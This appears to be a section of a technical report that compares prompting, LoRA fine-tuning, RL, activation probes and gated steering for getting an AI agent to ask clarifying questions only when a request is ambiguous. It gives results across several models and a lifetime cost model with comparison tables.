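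The evidence doesn't support ranking the three methods on burden. The paper reports a lower burden for LoRA, at 0.205 on all layers and 0.225 on the selected layers, than for gated steering, at 0.385. These figures match the first of three runs. In the other two, gated steering reduced burden by more than either LoRA did. Averaged over all three runs, the reductions are 84 per cent for gated steering, 85 per cent for LoRA on the selected layers and 82 per cent for LoRA on all layers. The measure is also noisy. In the first run, gated steering's reduction ranged from 45 to 95 per cent when only the simulated overseer's random choices changed.

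Their side effects differ more clearly. LoRA on all layers made the model ask fewer questions even when it should have asked. It also introduced a new fault. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, the agent repeated a question the user had just answered. With gated steering, the agent acted on two to four more ambiguous requests per run without asking. The increase is small, but delivering the wrong draft is worse than asking a needless question, and the burden formula counts both errors equally. Wang and colleagues found a related trade-off. Their gated method, ASA, made fewer needless tool calls than LoRA but missed more of the needed ones.

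### The same LoRAs on other models

The result on Qwen2.5-3B suggests that it is better to train only the layers where steering works, but Zavattari and colleagues found that this was usually the worse choice elsewhere. A run passed if it at least halved both interventions and burden, lost no more than 10 legitimate questions, and lowered the score on a 50-item test of general ability by no more than 5 points.

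| Model | LoRA on selected layers, runs passed | LoRA on all layers, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Some failures on the selected layers were severe. Gemma-2-2B stopped asking questions altogether, and Mistral-Nemo-12B lost between 51 and 92 legitimate questions. OLMo-3-7B lost 12 to 15, just over the limit. Phi-4's results are harder to judge because its burden was already low. All three of its runs removed at least 61 per cent of total failures, including the two that failed the criteria.

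An experiment on Gemma-2-2B gives one possible explanation. With LoRA on only three layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask for clarification. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to act on clear requests and ask about ambiguous ones. But Qwen2.5-3B learned the same distinction with 8 of its 36 layers, so the proportion needed differs between models.

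The researchers twice wrote down a rule for predicting which LoRA would work, and both rules failed on new models, so a developer would have to train and test both versions. LoRA on all layers passed nine of ten runs outside Qwen2.5-3B, so it is the better one to try first, provided the test includes requests on which the agent should ask.

Gated steering has less evidence behind it, since the researchers tested the complete system only on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, steering with the behaviour probe's direction reduced burden by 63 per cent, while a direction computed from instructions to always ask or never ask reduced it by 89 per cent with the same gate. The gate worked in both models, but the best steering direction differed between them.

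Correcting the model's context fixed one fault without steering or training. In early tests, three models repeated a question after the user had answered it, in 45 to 67 per cent of episodes. The agent's software had left the model's own first question out of the context. When the researchers put it back, the fault disappeared in both models they retested. A developer should check for such errors before trying any of these methods.

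### Adding up the cost over an agent's lifetime

The total cost of a method can be written as

C = S + U × m + c × n

S is the setup cost, U is the upkeep cost each time the model or tools change, and m is the number of those changes. The extra cost of each model call is c, and n is the number of calls. An agent makes one model call per step, so n can be far larger than the number of tasks.

For example, Zhao and colleagues trained a household-task agent with 12.2 GPU-hours of SFT, followed by 54 GPU-hours of RL. The calculation here uses their price of $2 an hour for an H20 chip throughout. For gated steering, it uses Cui and Chen's figure of 103 seconds, or 0.03 GPU-hours. They measured that on question answering with different chips, so the true figure for an agent would be higher.

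Everything else here is an assumption. Staff time costs $100 an hour. The team labels 600 episodes, as many as Zavattari and colleagues collected per run, at one minute each. A test covers 200 episodes at three minutes each. The team needs 10 hours to write a prompt or set up SFT, and another 100 to build an environment and a grader for RL. Gated steering takes 25 hours for the serving hook (the code that reads and changes activations while the model runs) and 15 more for the probes, layer and strength. The model or tools change four times, and the agent makes a million calls. The prompt instruction is 100 tokens long, and input tokens cost $0.40 per million, the price Zhao and colleagues give for GPT-5-mini.

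| | Prompt | SFT | SFT, then RL | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per build | 0 | 12.2 | 66.2 | 0.03 |
| Staff hours to build | 10 | 10 | 110 | 40 |
| Staff hours to label | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff hours to test | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Setup cost** | $2,000 | $3,024 | $13,132 | $6,000 |
| Staff hours per change, with retesting | 15 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| **Upkeep for four changes** | $6,000 | $8,098 | $16,530 | $12,000 |
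| **Extra cost of a million calls** | $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | $8,040 | $11,122 | $29,662 | $18,000 |

GPU time is about 1 per cent of the total cost for SFT and 2 per cent for RL. Over five builds, gated steering saves $122 of GPU time compared with SFT. That pays for about an hour and a quarter of staff time, but under the assumptions used here, steering takes 70 more staff hours than SFT.

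Labelling costs more than the GPU time for SFT if it takes more than 1.5 seconds per episode. It can cost less than the table shows if a program does it or the training set is small. Zavattari and colleagues labelled their episodes with a program that had the right answer, and Cui and Chen found that going from 12 to 2,400 training questions improved their vectors only moderately. But a small training set doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed for testing.

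At these prices, the serving hook costs as much as about 100 SFT runs. If an existing plug-in such as Ko and colleagues' saved the 25 hours of work on the hook, the total for gated steering would fall to $15,500, which is still more than the total for SFT. The difference would be smaller for a team that already runs probes on its agent and wants to correct a second behaviour. That team could also try several vectors in an afternoon and remove any that caused trouble, a benefit the totals don't include.

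Retesting costs $5,000 with every method, which is 62 per cent of the total for prompting. Ten hours per test may be too little. Zavattari and colleagues found five bugs in their own testing software, one of which garbled the unmodified model's replies and made every fix look better than it was. Doubling the testing time would add $5,000 to each total and shrink the relative differences between them.

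If the prompt is long, the cheapest method depends on the number of calls. Adding ten 200-token examples to the prompt would cost $800 per million calls at the full input price. SFT would then become cheaper than prompting after about 3.9 million calls, and gated steering after 12.5 million. Providers often charge less for text that repeats between requests, which would raise both break-even points. The table also includes no running cost for steering, but a hook that slows the serving software would make every call more expensive.

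GPU time is the largest cost only in much larger training runs. For RL in this example, GPU time would cost as much as the staff time for setup at 6,500 GPU-hours, about 100 times what Zhao and colleagues used. Frontier training can use far more than that, as the estimates of computing cost per task showed, so a method that avoids RL could save a great deal there if it achieved the same result. The totals don't measure results. The SFT run in the example made the household agent worse, the RL run made it better, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test steering on it.

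### The methods side by side

An asterisk marks a cell that lacks direct evidence. The largest gap is that no comparison in this section tests steering against full RL on long agent tasks. The dollar setup costs come from the example above and depend on its assumptions.

| Method | Access needed | Setup cost | Running cost | Reliability | New abilities | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
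| Prompting | Ordinary API | Lowest, $2,000 | Extra tokens on every call | Strong on AxBench, but one instruction backfired on Qwen2.5-3B | Can supply information, but teaches no lasting skill* | Edit or delete the text |
| SFT or LoRA | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | $3,000 with existing tools | None if the update is part of the weights | Passed most ask-or-act runs on all layers, but can suppress wanted behaviour | Possible with good examples | Remove the LoRA or restore the old weights |
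| RL | Weights or a training service, plus an environment and a grader | Highest, $13,000 | None by itself, but episodes may grow longer | Can improve whole tasks; ranking against steering on long agent tasks unknown* | Best prospects of the six, though researchers dispute how far they go* | Restore the old weights |
| Steering | Permission to change activations | Little GPU time, but a hook and tests | Close to zero; effect on serving speed unmeasured* | Varies by input and model; no test against full RL on long agent tasks* | Little sign of any | Turn it off at once |
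| Probe alone | Permission to read activations | Labels, a hook and a threshold* | Close to zero, plus the cost of handling alarms | Depends on the false positive rate and on new data; changes nothing by itself | None | Turn it off at once |
| Gated steering | Permission to read and change activations | $6,000 | Close to zero; effect on serving speed unmeasured* | Good on two small models in a toy task, no clear gain on medical questions; no test against full RL on long agent tasks* | None when the model lacked the ability | Turn it off at once |
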